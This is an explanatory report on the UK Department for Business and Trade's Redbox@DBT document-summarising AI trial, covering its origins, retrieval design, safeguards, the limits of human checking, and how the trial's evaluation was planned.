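# The Redbox AI trial at the UK Department for Business and Trade and its evaluation

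## What Redbox is and how it reached the Department for Business and Trade

Redbox@DBT is an artificial intelligence tool for questioning and summarising documents and drafting from them. The UK Department for Business and Trade (DBT) adapted it from another government team's code and tried it on its own staff from December 2024 to March 2025. The UK government published an evaluation of the tool on 28 September 2026. The evaluators looked at the benefits and difficulties of using the tool and at staff attitudes to AI, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Redbox@DBT trial* (2026), the web page that accompanies the 53-page report.

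The publisher has a different name from the ministry that ran the trial because DBT became the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST) in July 2026, when the prime minister, Andy Burnham, rearranged several ministries. Journalists described this as a merger of DBT with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), as in Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026). The government called it a renaming of DBT in its fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, and divided DSIT's work among several departments. The Cabinet Office, the ministry at the centre of government, took the lead on AI adoption across the civil service, which is the policy area where BIST's findings about Redbox are most relevant.

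### Sensitive papers and public chatbots

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, created DBT on 7 February 2023 when he broke up the old business ministry, according to Designing Buildings' *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*. Its staff negotiated trade agreements, sought foreign investment, and worked on company law and product safety, which all produce long documents in specialised language. In *Generative AI in government* (Laing and Coyne, 2024), a DBT blog post with several contributors, Will Langdale attributed the volume of documents to the government's need for fairness, transparency and rigour. According to *DBT*, the department's public record of the tool, these documents include old and new policy papers, negotiation strategy, briefings and minutes, safety standards, legal text, and information on companies that might invest in Britain. Staff summarised, searched and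 compared them by hand.

Such work looks well suited to a large language model (LLM), a computer program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict which word is likely to come next. Given a question or a document, it builds its reply by repeatedly choosing among plausible next words. This produces fluent summaries and drafts, but they can contain equally fluent errors because a likely sentence may be false, so the user has to check the result against the source.

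By 2023 anyone could use an LLM through a public chatbot such as ChatGPT. Civil servants could too, but not for most of their actual papers. In June 2023 the Central Digital and Data Office's *The use of generative AI in government* told them never to enter information into public tools if it was classified or sensitive, or if it revealed government intentions not yet public. The January 2024 version of the fuller *Guidance to civil servants on use of generative AI* explained that the government had no oversight of what a chatbot's owner did with text entered into it, and that the systems might learn from that text. Even a question could reveal government plans, because an official who asked a chatbot to draft a paper on a change of policy would first have to tell it what the new policy was.

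The Cabinet Office went further and banned ChatGPT. DBT let its staff use public models, but not with classified information. This exclusion is broad because, under the government's *Guidance 1.1* on handling everyday information, everything the government creates or processes counts as "Official" unless someone gives it a higher classification. Official is the lowest classification level and covers most government work, from published leaflets to unpublished advice.

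Within that level, some documents are marked "Official-Sensitive". The marking applies to information that is not meant for release and would interest hostile actors, activists or the media. Its loss could also do moderate, short-term damage to the government, the economy, foreign relations or an individual. The marking is an instruction to handle the document with more care and does not change its classification level, as the government explained in *'OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE' data and IT* (2017). A negotiating position in trade talks is an obvious candidate. DBT named trade negotiations and disputes as the main sensitive subjects in material its staff might upload.

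The objection to public chatbots was thus about who held the text. A department could meet it by running a tool on its own systems or by using a supplier's tool under a contract that guaranteed secure processing. Feryal Clark, a DSIT minister, described the same two routes for her department in May 2025, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025). Redbox took the first route. DBT also tried the second with Microsoft 365 Copilot, the commercial assistant inside Word, Outlook and Teams.

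### From a hackathon to a shared tool

Redbox began as the winning entry in a hackathon held in London from 26 to 28 July 2023 by Evidence House, a scheme run from 10 Downing Street to teach civil servants data science and AI. The team of civil servants and one doctoral student used an LLM to modernise the ministerial red box, the case in which officials send a minister papers to read and decide on. According to City, University of London's *Riad Ibadullah excels as part of victorious Team Redux* (2023), their reward was an invitation to present the work at Downing Street that September.

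According to Mari da Veiga's *Imperial and civil servants join forces on AI for government challenges*, No 10 formed a prototyping team around the idea after the hackathon, and the prototype, by then called "Redbox Copilot" (unrelated to Microsoft's product), was trialled in ministers' private offices. These are the small staffs that manage a minister's papers and diary. People from several parts of the public sector contributed. NHS England's *Redbox Copilot* reports that the health service contributors worked mainly on getting the tool to give references for its statements.

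These first tests were small. On 18 January 2024, Alex Burghart, a Cabinet Office minister, told Parliament that a few private offices were testing an alpha, or early, version of Redbox Copilot (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). When asked which offices, he listed three: his own, that of the Cabinet Secretary, who heads the civil service, and that of the civil service's chief operating officer (Parallel Parliament, *Ministers' Private Offices*, 2024).

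The tool's long-term owner was the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI), a team of 30 that the government set up in the Cabinet Office in November 2023 to build AI tools in-house. By May 2024, according to Burghart in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2024), i.AI was working on "Redbox Multitool", a general assistant for civil servants based on the ministerial version. In under a year, a tool to help ministers with their reading had become one for any official with a long document. i.AI also released the source code openly, so that other departments could copy and change the program and run it on their own computers.

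After the general election of July 2024, the new government moved i.AI from the Cabinet Office to DSIT. By that September the team had grown to more than 40 staff (Trendall, 2024, *AI unit grows to more than 40 staff after move to DSIT*), and in January 2025 it became part of the Government Digital Service, still inside DSIT. These moves explain why documents of the period variously credit Redbox to No 10, the Cabinet Office and DSIT, although it was one continuous software project.

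In February 2025 the original Redbox had about 2,000 users in the Cabinet Office, DSIT and No 10, and was gaining roughly 150 a week, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *DSIT*, the public record of i.AI's version. Users put some 7,000 documents through it that month, including grant evaluations, invoices and policies. A few Scotland Office officials also had access, their minister said (Parallel Parliament, *Scotland Office*, 2025). In an answer of 16 May 2025, Clark said Redbox was available in DSIT, the Prime Minister's Office and the Cabinet Office, and that DBT ran its own instance (Parallel Parliament, *Government Departments*, 2025).

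### DBT makes its own copy

DBT had been involved with the project since the tool was called Redbox Copilot. By July 2024 it had seconded a member of staff to 10 Downing Street to work on the tool, and it hoped to learn whether an LLM could produce the specialised summaries civil servants need as accurately as people and faster. In *How generative AI is accelerating outcomes in DBT*, Laing (2024) reported that the department's AI Enablement team had Redbox running on DBT's own systems within a month. He credited the secondment, joint workshops, regular meetings with i.AI and, above all, the open code.

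A month is fast for government software, but that was only the time needed to get an existing program working. Clearance for Official-Sensitive documents came later. In November 2024 Laing listed it among the tasks for the next six months, and the first DBT users worked with ordinary Official material. By the time of the main trial, the department's data protection and cyber security teams had approved Redbox for Official-Sensitive material, making it the first LLM product that DBT staff could use for such documents.

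DBT used its own version of Redbox instead of asking i.AI for accounts on the original, partly because i.AI's code was already mature and free to take, and DBT had innovation money to spend. Its senior leaders also wanted to find out whether the tool would help their staff. They were already planning a separate study of Microsoft's Copilot, and Redbox gave them a second tool to test.

DBT also wanted a different product. Its developers planned audio input, document comparison, connections to internal databases and the government's legislation website, and document collections that a small team could share. i.AI's developers instead aimed for "the thinnest possible wrapper" around the commercial LLMs, because they had found that detailed built-in instructions helped with some tasks but produced confusing answers in others. Simplicity made sense for an all-purpose assistant used by thousands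 of officials in several departments, while a ministry whose staff spend their days on trade texts and company files could justify special features. A single version of the program could hardly have met both needs.

DBT therefore developed its copy "entirely independently", in the words of its public record. It had to pay for the upkeep itself, and it kept a dedicated product team throughout the trial, with contractors making up less than half of the developers. The department could also decide for itself what to build and when to stop, which mattered once i.AI retired the original in late 2025. DBT's staff usually still called their copy just "Redbox". The name in the evaluation, Redbox@DBT, is clearer, because by the winter of 2024 the two tools were becoming different, though they had developed from the same one.

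### The first test, with 15 people

Before the main trial, DBT ran a small one for three months in 2024, in which 15 people used the tool in their work. They came from the office of the Permanent Secretary (the department's most senior official), the chief scientific adviser's office, the digital secretariat, the investment policy team and a few other places. Laing reported the results that November, mostly in the users' own words.

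The most detailed account came from a policy adviser on company law, who had used Redbox to identify themes in a body of material. The adviser called the summaries "invaluable" and "certainly time saving", and compared using the tool to having subject specialists in the room. Redbox did not find one theme the adviser was looking for, changes in the nature of the labour market. It returned other themes, which the adviser judged valid and took as a useful correction to professional bias. The adviser may be right, but a user would see the same result if Redbox had missed a theme that was in the material, and only an independent reading of that material could show which happened.

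Another user, in a policy team, thought the tool worked best for people who already knew the subject. This makes sense because LLMs can make plausible mistakes that someone who knows the field will spot but a newcomer would pass on. Results from experienced advisers may therefore not carry over to the junior staff who join a larger rollout.

Laing concluded only that there "may be nuanced ways" for AI tools to help civil servants. He was writing when departments had to find £5.5 billion of savings in a single year, which made it tempting to count an AI tool's benefits early. He noted that few of the studies promoting AI warned against assuming that it brings efficiency everywhere, and he cited the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects much smaller gains on complex tasks.

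He could not have gone much further on this evidence. DBT published no timings or error counts from the test. Users who feel quicker may be right, but they haven't measured how long the job would have taken without the tool, and they can easily overlook the time spent checking its output. If a summary saves an hour of reading but takes forty minutes to check, it saves only twenty minutes. The test also involved only fifteen people, several of them in the offices of senior officials, so it is a poor guide to the whole department. It excluded Official-Sensitive papers, the documents for which DBT most needed a tool of its own.

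DBT's evaluators knew what stronger evidence would require. In the July 2024 blog post, Martina Marjanovic set out a framework for trials of LLM tools in public services. Ideally, the department would give the tool to some users at random, withhold it from a comparison group, and measure both groups before and after the trial. The comparison group shows what would have happened without the tool. The same reasoning applies to tools used by staff. In *Understanding the evaluations role in measuring the impact of AI interventions*, Chivite-Matthews, Rossi and colleagues (2025) applied much the same test to AI projects in general, asking whether a tool does better than no action, how often it errs, and whether evaluators can find a sound comparison group.

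The volunteers' testimony was enough for the decision DBT faced in late 2024, which was whether to let more people try software it already had running. Comments from fifteen volunteers could establish that the tool worked, that some officials had found real uses for it, and which tasks were worth measuring. Estimating the time or money saved required the larger trial, which began in December.

### Timeline

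| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2023 | Rishi Sunak's government creates DBT. |
| June 2023 | Civil servants receive the first rules against putting sensitive information into public AI tools. |
| July 2023 | The red box project wins the Evidence House hackathon. |
| November 2023 | The government sets up i.AI in the Cabinet Office. |
| January 2024 | A few private offices are testing Redbox Copilot. |
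| July 2024 | The new government announces i.AI's move to DSIT. |
| 2024 | DBT sets up its own copy in a month and tests it with 15 people; it reports on the test in November. |
| December 2024 to March 2025 | DBT runs the main trial of Redbox@DBT. |
| January 2025 | i.AI joins the Government Digital Service. |
| December 2025 | i.AI retires the original Redbox code. |
| February 2026 | DBT explains its tool's new name, DBT Assist. |
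| July 2026 | BIST replaces DBT. |
| 28 September 2026 | BIST publishes the evaluation of the trial. |

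## How Redbox@DBT answered a question

On 16 October 2025 DBT, which built the tool, published its own algorithmic transparency record for it, a standard form on which a public body explains how and why it uses an algorithmic tool. Government departments have to publish such records, according to the Government Digital Service's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub*, but *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025) limits the duty to tools that deal directly with the public or have a significant influence on decisions that affect it. Only staff used Redbox@DBT, so it could fall under the duty only through its influence on decisions. The record describes the tool as it stood during the trial, since the usage figures date from February 2025 and DBT refers to the end of the trial as still to come.

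Redbox@DBT used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds passages relevant to a request and gives them to an LLM along with the request. According to *AI Insights*, government guidance updated in December 2025, RAG gives a model outside knowledge without changing its weights, the numbers it learned in training. A commercial model can therefore answer questions about a negotiating brief that was never in its training data. Deleting a document from a RAG system is also much easier than making a trained model forget it.

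### From document to vectors

When an official uploaded a document, the software cut it into short passages called chunks. One reason is that an LLM can process only a limited amount of text at once. In its figures for the original Redbox, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology put the limit for the Claude 3 models at 200,000 tokens, or about 150,000 words. Most policy papers would fit within that, though a large collection might not. Chunks also make searching more precise, because a passage usually covers one or two subjects rather than the dozens in a long paper.

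An Amazon model, Titan Text Embeddings V2, then turned each chunk into a vector embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. By default Titan produces 1,024 numbers, according to *Amazon Titan Text Embeddings models* (2026), the documentation from Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS. The numbers work like coordinates, so just as two numbers fix a direction on a sheet of paper, 1,024 numbers fix a direction in a space with 1,024 dimensions. The software stored the embeddings in an index so that it could compare them with later requests.

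If the software splits a rule and its exception into separate chunks, a later search may find only the rule. Titan accepts up to 50,000 characters at a time, but AWS recommends dividing documents into paragraphs or sections for retrieval. DBT aimed for "semantically meaningful segments", which suggests a similar approach, but did not publish their size.

Titan works best in English, and AWS warns that results are poorer when the question and the document are in different languages. Redbox@DBT took questions in English, so a trade official who uploaded another government's draft in Spanish could expect weaker retrieval.

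### Sorting the request

The software next classified the user's request, for example as a search, a summary or a chat, and sent it to the matching workflow. A search for one fact may need only one paragraph, while a fair summary has to draw on the whole document. The words "summarise this paper" also contain almost nothing about the paper's subject, so they are a poor guide to which passages matter. If the software misclassified a summary request as a search, the answer could be poor even if every later step worked.

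The Department for Business and Trade (DBT) also described an "agentic" layer that selected which tools to use for each request and how to combine their results. Besides the user's documents, it could draw on GOV.UK, the government's website, and live searches of Wikipedia. i.AI's original Redbox did not search the internet. The extra sources gave DBT's staff more background, but an answer could now mix a department's own brief with a Wikipedia article that anyone can edit. A live search also sends search terms to an outside website, and DBT did not explain in the record how it kept sensitive details out of those terms.

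### The similarity threshold

To find relevant chunks, a system of this kind turns the request into a vector as well and measures how closely it points in the same direction as each chunk's vector. Redbox@DBT used cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two:

cosine similarity = (q · c) / (‖q‖ × ‖c‖)

Here q is the vector for the request and c is the vector for a chunk. The dot product, q · c, is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers. The length of a vector, ‖q‖ or ‖c‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Dividing by the lengths means that only the vectors' directions affect the score. The score is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

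DBT set the threshold at 0.65, which corresponds to an angle of about 49 degrees. Chunks with lower scores did not reach the LLM.

This example uses an invented brief and vectors of two numbers instead of 1,024. An official asks what tariff another country wants on car parts, and the vector for this question is (1, 0). One passage in the brief gives the tariff. Another, ten pages later, states that the demand lapses if Britain accepts Annex B. The vectors for the question and the two passages all have a length of 1, so each passage's score is the dot product of its vector and the question's.

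| Passage | Vector | Calculation | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the tariff | (0.8, 0.6) | 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 | 0.8 | Kept |
| Explains when the demand lapses | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 | 0.6 | Dropped |

The passage about Annex B changes the answer, but it scores lower because it mentions neither cars nor tariffs. The LLM receives only the passage with the tariff and reports the demand as if it were unconditional. Its answer would mislead a minister even though it matches the source it cites.

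A lower threshold would have let the Annex B passage through, along with more irrelevant passages. Engineers measure this trade-off with precision, the share of retrieved passages that are relevant, and recall, the share of relevant passages that the system retrieves. If a document has ten relevant passages and the software returns six of them and nothing else, precision is 100% and recall is 60%. DBT chose 0.65 after "intensive testing" to ensure that the tool retrieved only relevant information, which is a test of precision. Recall may matter more to an official preparing a negotiating position, but DBT published no figure for either measure.

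DBT called 0.65 a high threshold, while Ideaport Riga's documentation for its own RAG software describes a default of 0.75 as moderate. Both descriptions may be fair, because embedding models spread their scores differently. A threshold is hard to judge without testing it on the model and documents it will be used with.

Many systems instead retrieve a fixed number of the best matches, however weak those are. A threshold has the advantage of returning nothing when nothing fits. But the LLM still has to respond, and *AI Insights* warns that a model may invent details to produce a coherent answer when the retrieved sources are incomplete or contradictory.

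### The answer and its citations

Claude 3 Sonnet, an LLM from Anthropic, wrote all the answers. DBT accessed it through Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models from several developers, and considered it the best model available there at the time. Users of i.AI's version could choose among models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Because DBT's users all had the same model, its evaluators didn't have to account for differences between models.

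The Department for Business and Trade (DBT) cited the model's scores on public tests as evidence of its quality. The model scored 79% on a broad test of general reasoning, 92.3% on school arithmetic, and between 40.5% and 55.1% on harder mathematics. These scores are weak evidence of how well it would summarise a consultation response or a set of product safety rules. DBT planned to add Inspect, a framework for testing AI systems, to its checks on the tool. Until then, its evidence on the quality of answers came from retrieval tests, user research and users' feedback.

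The answers included citations to the uploaded documents, which users could open and read. This is an advantage over a plain chatbot, because an official who sees a surprising figure can quickly check whether it is in the source. DBT later made the citations point to specific pages (Dennen and Chernbumroong, 2026, *From Redbox to DBT Assist*), which makes these checks quicker.

Citations are attached only to statements in a summary, so they cannot show that it is complete. Even perfect citations would not have revealed the missing labour market theme that the company law adviser noticed in the 15-person test. Some statements may also have had no source, because DBT expected staff to use the tool for information from the model's training as well as from documents, and it promised citations only where an answer drew on a source.

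### Intended uses and limits

DBT intended the tool for summarising long policy papers and briefings, finding details in personnel policies and internal guidance, exploring a subject through a series of questions, and combining information from several documents. DBT ruled out using it for real-time decisions, work in which an error could have severe consequences, tasks that needed advanced reasoning or planning, and highly sensitive or classified material that required strict security. The last exclusion must mean material above Official-Sensitive, because DBT had cleared the tool for documents with that marking.

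These limits are harder to apply than they look. An official who asks for a summary of a negotiating strategy is using the tool as DBT intended, but a mistake in the summary could do damage if it shaped an offer to another government. DBT intended the tool for gathering and analysing information and left the weighing of options to people. It acknowledged that the tool could still shape decisions by selecting what people saw. Omissions are a particular problem because the experts who later weigh the options may never learn that something is missing.

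### Storage, access and approvals

Only the official who uploaded a document could open it in Redbox@DBT. But the Department for Business and Trade (DBT) also kept a copy of every interaction with the tool in Data Workspace, its internal data store. Product team members, data scientists, evaluators and relevant senior leaders could ask for access if they had a valid reason. Nobody could reach the data from the open internet. Staff with permission used DBT's own systems, which required a secure connection and a departmental login. DBT described the store as "air gapped" for this reason, though the term normally means physically cut off from other networks.

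An answer about a sensitive document will often repeat parts of it, so someone reading the stored interactions could learn some of the document's contents without opening it. The original Redbox had stricter rules. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, i.AI kept its data in the UK for 30 days, and even administrators could not see it. DBT gave no deletion period in its record. Its more open arrangement had a purpose, since evaluators can learn much more about how people use a tool if they can study what people asked it. DBT recognised the privacy risk, noting that the subject and tone of someone's questions over time might identify them. For its usage reports, it used pseudonyms and grouped the figures, for example by directorate.

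Before the trial, the team took the tool through DBT's internal risk and assurance process and its Technical Design Authority, which reviews the design of new systems. It also completed data protection assessments, including one specifically for LLMs. All the contractors held security clearance. i.AI had also arranged penetration testing for the original Redbox, in which specialists look for ways to break into a system. DBT did not mention testing its own copy this way, though it may have done so. These reviews are mainly about whether documents are safe inside the tool and provide much less information about whether its answers are right.

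### Training and error reports

DBT said its training was "fairly minimal" because LLMs are intuitive. New users received a guide to the tool's features and how they should and should not use it. They could also attend regular webinars, read short on-screen explanations and ask the product team questions in a shared Teams channel. The guidance covered common errors and possible bias. Judging whether a fluent answer has left out half of an argument takes more skill than typing a question, and an intuitive interface does not help users do it.

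Users could report a response as incorrect, incomplete or contrary to their instructions, and could describe the problem in their own words. Data scientists monitored these reports and used them to fix or improve the tool, and software sorted the feedback by topic for a monitoring dashboard. i.AI had a simpler system in which users rated helpfulness from one to five stars, which gives developers less information.

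Reports like these help find faults but are a poor basis for estimating how common those faults are. Users can report only what they notice, and many will rephrase the question instead of reporting the fault. The option to mark an answer "incomplete" was sensible, but it helps only users who already know what the answer should have contained, so the reports will tend to undercount omissions especially.

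### What checking catches and what it costs

DBT's main safeguard was to advise users to verify every output and make them responsible for confirming that the information was true. Officials had a strong reason to check the outputs because, as Dennen and Chernbumroong point out, any AI summary they put into a submission to ministers goes out under their own name.

A user who follows the citations will usually catch a wrong date, an invented quotation or a claim that the source contradicts. Someone who knows the subject may also spot a statement that is accurate but misleading. But following citations will not reveal a relevant passage that the search step left out. The only sure way to find one is to read the document, which takes the time the tool was meant to save.

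People also check less carefully than instructions assume. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, says in its guidance *Human review* that reviewers of AI decisions need knowledge, experience, authority and independence. It names automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, as one cause of reviews that achieve nothing. Redbox@DBT made no decisions, but these four requirements are a useful test of its safeguard. Its users had enough authority, since they could discard any draft they had asked for. Their knowledge varied with the subject. They had little independence, because they were checking answers they had requested themselves and wanted to finish the task.

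Government Communications' *The Mitigating ‘Hidden’ AI Risks Toolkit* (2025) adds lack of time as a barrier, because users who turned to AI to speed things up may not want to "waste time checking the outputs". The government's communications staff wrote the toolkit after building their own AI tool, also called Assist but separate from DBT's. They give an invented example of an analyst with an urgent briefing to write on an unfamiliar policy, who looks only for obvious mistakes and passes on false information that colleagues then repeat. The example does not show how often this happens, but it is plausible because an official with a tight deadline and an unfamiliar subject has the most to gain from a summary and is badly placed to check it.

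Checking can even take more time than the tool saves. GovInsider's opinion piece *If your AI risk register says ‘human review', send it back* gives the example of a tool that saves ten minutes of drafting but whose output takes an experienced colleague fifteen minutes to check. The organisation then loses five minutes, and a more expensive person may be doing the work.

Suppose a paper takes 90 minutes to read. An official spends 10 minutes getting and reading a summary with 15 cited statements, then two minutes checking each statement. This takes 40 minutes in total, 50 fewer than reading the paper. If the official also reads the full paper to make sure the summary hasn't missed anything important, the saving disappears.

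Redbox's output is easier to check for some tasks than for others. An official who asks where a paper mentions a certain regulation can confirm a correct answer by opening the cited page, but if Redbox finds no mention, the official may have to search the whole paper to confirm that. Officials can easily check a redraft of their own text, because they know what it should contain, or a summary of a document they have already read. An official who reports saving 50 minutes on summarising an unfamiliar document could have received a sound summary or one with a serious gap that nobody found, and the reported saving would be the same.

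## The trial of December 2024 to March 2025 and what its evaluation reported

According to the Department for Business and Trade (DBT), about 200 of its staff were taking part in the trial of Redbox@DBT in February 2025, and around 50 of them used the tool each day. The department's evaluators planned to study the participants through surveys, a week-long diary, interviews and usage data.

The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's web page for the finished report lists the subjects covered but gives no results. The account below therefore covers the trial's design and the questions it could answer, but not the report's response rates, its conclusions, or its findings on time saved or lost, errors, satisfaction, differences between groups of staff, changes in attitude, or costs.

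### The people in the trial

The trial had about thirteen times as many participants as the 15-person test before it. Reporting on that test in November 2024, Laing said the team would give more colleagues access, look for uses specific to DBT's different professions, and build features to support them. In its later public record of the tool, DBT referred to "test groups" but did not explain how it had chosen them. Volunteers would probably have been keener on AI than their colleagues, and teams put forward by managers because they had a lot to read would have had more to gain than most. Either would be a sensible way to find good uses for a new tool, but would make the average result a poor forecast for the whole department.

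The usage figure also doesn't show how use was spread across the 200 participants. Fifty users a day over a five-day week makes 250 days of use, an average of 1.25 per participant. Nearly everyone may have opened the tool once or twice a week, or 50 people may have used it every day while the other 150 had stopped using it. DBT would have good reason to expand the tool in the first case and to find out what had gone wrong in the second.

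Participants could ask the product team questions directly, and the team maintained and developed the tool daily. Staff in a larger rollout might not get as much help. Because the tool kept changing, someone who gave up after a bad answer in December was judging an earlier version than someone who started in February.

The trial officially ended on 31 March 2025, but DBT arranged for the developers to maintain the tool through April and for existing users to keep their access. If senior leaders approved further work, the team was ready to add users, bring in better or more specialised models, or build new features.

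### What DBT wanted to know

The evaluators wanted to know whether the tool helped, which staff and kinds of work benefited most, and whether wider use brought unforeseen risks. Staff attitudes to AI also matter, because officials who distrust a tool may not use it, even if it works well.

The evaluators were from DBT's own digital evaluation team, which includes social researchers, statisticians, performance analysts and economists. As insiders, they could easily access the tool's stored data and talk to its developers. But they were also assessing a tool that their colleagues had built and their senior leaders had wanted to try, which is one reason it matters that the full report is public.

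Chivite-Matthews and colleagues, who set out the team's plans in April 2025, distinguish four kinds of evaluation. Monitoring tracks key figures over time. Process evaluation examines whether a project is running as intended and what its managers can learn from it. Impact evaluation measures what difference the project made, and value-for-money evaluation assesses whether the benefits justify the cost. The plans for Redbox@DBT included elements of all four, but they were much stronger on process than on impact, because every method relied on people who had the tool and none of the published plans included a comparison group.

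DBT described its methods first in the public record, which it drafted before the trial ended, and then in the April plan. The two descriptions differ in several places.

| Part of the evaluation | Public record | April 2025 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Survey before and after access | Expectations of the tool; changes in productivity, for individuals and for tasks | Changes in how people do tasks; whether the tool matches their expectations |
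| One-week diary | Usage, self-reported time savings, satisfaction and risks | Range of uses, effects on productivity and unforeseen problems |
| Interviews | A sample of trial participants | A sample of people with both Redbox@DBT and Copilot |
| Usage dashboard | Included | Not mentioned |
| Comparison with Copilot | Not mentioned | A second phase of the evaluation |
| Economic analysis | Detailed cost-benefit analysis | Cost-effectiveness analysis |

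The April plan, a blog post, describes the survey and diary as future work, although it was published two weeks after the trial officially ended. The evaluators are very unlikely to have left the survey that late, since half of it had to be sent to people before they got the tool. DBT said in the record that its evaluators were already collecting data, so the blog post was probably published late.

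### The survey before and after access

The evaluators planned to survey users before they received access and again afterwards. The first survey provides a baseline, since people who have used a tool for three months may not remember accurately how they worked without it. It also records what users expected. Someone who hoped for finished briefings may be disappointed by rough first drafts that would please someone who expected very little. Without the first survey, the evaluators could mistake a difference in expectations for a difference in the tool's usefulness.

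Comparing the two rounds shows what changed, but not whether the tool caused it, because other things were changing too. The trial ran over Christmas and up to the end of the government's financial year, so workloads may have been quite different at the start and the end. Outside events can influence attitudes to AI at least as much as workloads. In early 2025, in the middle of the trial, the government launched its AI Opportunities Action Plan, a programme to speed up the use of AI across the country. If staff were more favourable to AI in March than in December, the reason might be the tool or how much they had been hearing about AI from ministers.

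The number of people who answer both rounds of the survey also matters. The April plan was for the first phase to involve "the majority of Redbox users", which would mean more than 100 people if the trial had 200. If exactly 100 of those 200 answered the second survey and 80 found the tool useful, the share among respondents would be 80%. The share among all participants could be anywhere from 40%, if none of the others found it useful, to 90%, if all of them did. The extremes are unlikely, but people who have stopped using a tool are often less likely to answer a survey about it, so the true figure would more likely be below 80% than above it.

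Small numbers are a greater problem for comparisons between professions, which DBT particularly wanted. If ten lawyers reply, one lawyer's answer changes the group's result by ten percentage points. A trial of this size could show that lawyers and trade negotiators used the tool for different things, but a small difference in how much each group gained would be hard to establish.

### The one-week diary

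In a diary study, people record each task they do with a tool, and how it went, over a set period. The evaluators asked participants to record for a week how they used Redbox@DBT, how much time they thought it saved them, how satisfied they were and what risks they noticed. People writing on the day can remember details, such as a summary taking three attempts, that they might forget by the time of a survey at the end of March.

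The entries also link time savings to particular tasks. An overall figure of 15 minutes saved per use, for example, could combine large savings on long reports with losses on short emails, and a manager deciding who should have the tool needs to know which tasks it speeds up and which it slows down. The April plan also described the diary as a way to discover unforeseen problems. A record of ordinary work is better for this than a list of questions written in advance. The evaluators had already learned of risks and benefits they had not thought of by talking to colleagues from different professions.

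Even if every user estimated the time saved exactly, the average would depend on which participants the evaluators included. Suppose 50 of the 200 participants use the tool every working day and save 20 minutes each time, while the rest never open it. The regular users save 100 minutes a week each, but the average across all participants is 25 minutes. A department planning to give the tool to everyone should use the 25-minute figure. If only the regular users return their diaries, the evaluators will see only the 100-minute figure.

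A single week may also not be typical of a team's work. A trade team might spend one week reading a partner country's proposals and the next in meetings about them, and the tool would be far more useful in the first. Collecting enough diaries from different teams evens out some of this variation, but it does not correct for a week when the whole department is unusually busy or quiet.

Errors found late are harder to account for. If a colleague finds a mistake in a summary a month later, correcting it may take more time than was saved, but the diary still contains only the saving. The later interviews could pick up some of these cases, if somebody had noticed the mistake by then.

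### Interviews and usage data

The interviews were meant to explore the same subjects as the survey and diary in more detail. They are the best of these methods for finding out why something happened. If a diary entry recorded that a comparison of two policy papers went badly, an interviewer could ask what the official wanted, what Redbox produced, and whether the official tried again or went back to reading. People who abandoned the tool are especially worth interviewing because they will have few or no diary entries. The evaluators planned to interview a "sample" of participants, but it is unclear from this whether they sought such people out.

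The usage dashboard tracked uptake and use automatically, so it did not rely on participants' memories and could show whether people kept using the tool after the novelty wore off. The numbers are hard to interpret, however, because DBT advised users to rephrase a question if the first answer was not what they needed. Five requests in ten minutes might mean that someone was getting a lot done or that the first four answers were unhelpful.

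The evaluators could also have checked a sample of diary entries against DBT's stored copies of the tool's output. For example, if a user reported a good summary of a consultation paper, someone who knew the subject could have compared the summary with the paper. Neither version of the plan mentions such a check.

### The planned comparison with Copilot

For the second phase, the evaluators planned to combine their findings on Redbox@DBT with those on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which DBT had piloted from October to December 2024. They also planned to use diaries and interviews to study some "cross-over users" who had both tools. They wanted to learn how the tools' capabilities differed, and which kinds of work and groups of staff each suited best.

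Comparing the tools using the same people removes one source of error. If Redbox's users were mostly policy advisers and Copilot's mostly administrators, a difference in reported savings might come from their jobs. Someone with both tools has the same job, manager and skill at writing requests when using either.

Someone with both tools chooses which to use for each task. An adviser might use Redbox@DBT for 80-page reports and Copilot for emails, saving 30 minutes with the first and five with the second. Redbox@DBT would look six times as good, but Copilot might also have saved 30 minutes on the reports. The adviser's choices are useful evidence about which tool suits which work, but a poor basis for deciding which tool to keep if the department can afford only one.

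Differences in experience with the tools could also distort the comparison. The Copilot pilot began two months before the Redbox trial, so many people with both tools may have known Copilot better at first. They were also an unusual group, since most of their colleagues had at most one AI tool.

A fairer test would have people do the same task with each tool, in varying order, and have someone else judge the results. DBT's evaluators planned something close to this, but only for Copilot. They would watch colleagues do a task with and without it to check the reported time savings. The April plan has no such exercise for Redbox@DBT, where it would have been particularly useful because a document tool is easy to test on documents whose contents the examiner already knows.

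Saving time also doesn't necessarily raise productivity. According to Civil Service World's *Copilot* (2025), DBT's Copilot evaluation found that most users saved time but found no evidence of higher productivity. That result may not hold for Redbox, which had different features and users, but it shows why the evaluators were right to plan questions about productivity as well as time saved.

### Counting the costs

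The two economic analyses that DBT promised differ. A cost-benefit analysis puts a money value on a tool's benefits and compares it with the costs, so it can show whether the tool is worth having. A cost-effectiveness analysis compares the cost of getting the same kind of result in different ways, such as the cost of each hour saved with Redbox@DBT and with Copilot. It avoids having to value an hour of an official's time, but the cheaper tool could still be a waste of money. DBT may have intended to do both, since the April plan links the cost-effectiveness analysis specifically to the comparison with Copilot.

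The tools' costs are hard to compare because they are structured differently. Copilot needs a licence for each user, whereas Redbox@DBT needed a product team regardless of the number of users, and its commercial model carried a charge that rose with use. If the team cost £400,000 a year (an invented figure), that would be £2,000 per user for 200 users but £200 per user for 2,000. An analysis based on the trial alone would therefore make Redbox look expensive, while one based on a full rollout would require assuming that later users gained as much as the first ones.

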